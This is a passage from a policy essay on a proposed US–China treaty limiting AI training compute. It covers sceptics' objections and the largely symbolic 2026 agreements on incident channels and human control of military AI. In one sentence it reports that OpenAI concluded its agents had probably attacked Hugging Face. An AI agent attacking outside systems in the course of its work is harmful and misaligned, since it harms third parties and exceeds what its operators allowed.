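A low limit makes violations easier to hide. A country that concealed 10,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations in less than three days. The chips would draw only about 15 megawatts, compared with a gigawatt or more for the largest AI sites. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. A limit nearer today's frontier would be easier to police but leave less margin for error.

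### The sceptics' case

The most discouraging precedent for a treaty on AI is probably the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Unlike that convention, MIRI's treaty would include inspections, but inspectors would still miss some of what the table lists. A government that believed superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals would also have more to gain from cheating than the Soviet Union did.

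Scher and colleagues acknowledge that honest compliance also has a drawback, because the United States would give up its lead. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says American companies need that lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has a point if whoever builds superintelligence first can control it, but if nobody can, the country that stops loses much less. The disagreement over a treaty is therefore partly about whether companies will learn to control superintelligence in time.

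The agreement could also concentrate power. Two governments would decide who may train models and what scientists may study, and would keep the details of their tests secret by default. They would also review whether an attack on another country's data centre had been justified. Belrose's fear that enforcing a pause could lead to tyranny applies more to these powers than to a promise between companies. Scher and colleagues answer that a race would be worse, because if anyone could control the first superintelligence, it would perhaps be only one to ten people. This is a strong reply for people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting these powers to prevent a danger they think is distant.

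Using force could make matters worse. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack instead led Iraq to start a secret and more determined weapons programme.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

MIRI imagines that the two countries would adopt its draft in stages, starting with modest promises and secure communication channels and then negotiating limits. The 2026 talks did not get past the first stage.

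Researchers at Fudan University credited President Trump's visit to Beijing in May with bringing AI into the two countries' strategic talks. On 20 September Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls stayed out of the talks. Relaxing those controls was one of the few things American negotiators could have offered China in return for limits on training.

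The US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and that the White House said it would meet by November. Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

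Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 14 November, about 150 people had gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to demand a treaty banning superintelligence, one of about 20 rallies that Stop the AI Race had announced around the world. On 16 November, the US tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres, and China threatened countermeasures.

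Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. In China's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the account names no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

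The agreement is relevant to gradual disempowerment, which most arms control would not address. But "involvement" could mean that a commander approves each strike or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warned in the VOA report that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves everything the software suggests would satisfy the rule without exercising any control.

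In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). The next day he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", which WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls a new move for him, but he gave no details. Perhaps he objects to rules written by many countries but not to a deal between two. MIRI's draft agreement starts with just the United States and China, but nothing Trump has said suggests that he would accept its limits.

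The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to agree his "Manchester compact" on AI a year later. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he proposes that humans keep control of AI systems, developers report incidents, independent experts check how companies manage risk, and the public share the benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute is expected to propose technical standards before Miami. But a Politico report of 4 December, retold in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, said Britain would probably begin private talks at the summit rather than make any substantive move.

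### Who or what produced these results

| Result by early December 2026 | Stage on the outcome ladder | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Promise | Its scope and how it would work |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Promise, described in detail only by the American side | A written text, definitions and checks |
| "Joint guardrails" | Promise to work something out | Any content |
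| Manchester compact | One government's proposal | American and Chinese consent |

None of these is a binding decision. Even the incident channel looked less certain by November, when The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore one.

Reuters first reported the planned dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). The AI workers' statement on pacing came a week later, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council about two months after the report, and the November rallies took place almost four months after it, so none of these can have started the talks. OpenAI had concluded only the day before the Reuters report that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. State interest is the best remaining explanation, since each government wanted to limit the danger from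 the other's AI without giving up its own.

The summer's incidents may still have influenced what the governments talked about, and an alert system is an obvious response to them. But rival powers tend to set up such systems anyway. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, before they had a test ban. The military promise extends Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

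Trump's "joint guardrails" are harder to explain, because he had resisted new guardrails as recently as September. He announced them amid a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and less than three weeks after his party lost Congress. Both the outages and the election loss could have made him more willing to bargain. The rallies are a weaker explanation, since they demanded a ban on superintelligence and he has not called for one. Campaigners most clearly influenced the test ban once Kennedy had a treaty text that needed votes in the Senate, and Trump and Xi have not yet produced a text.
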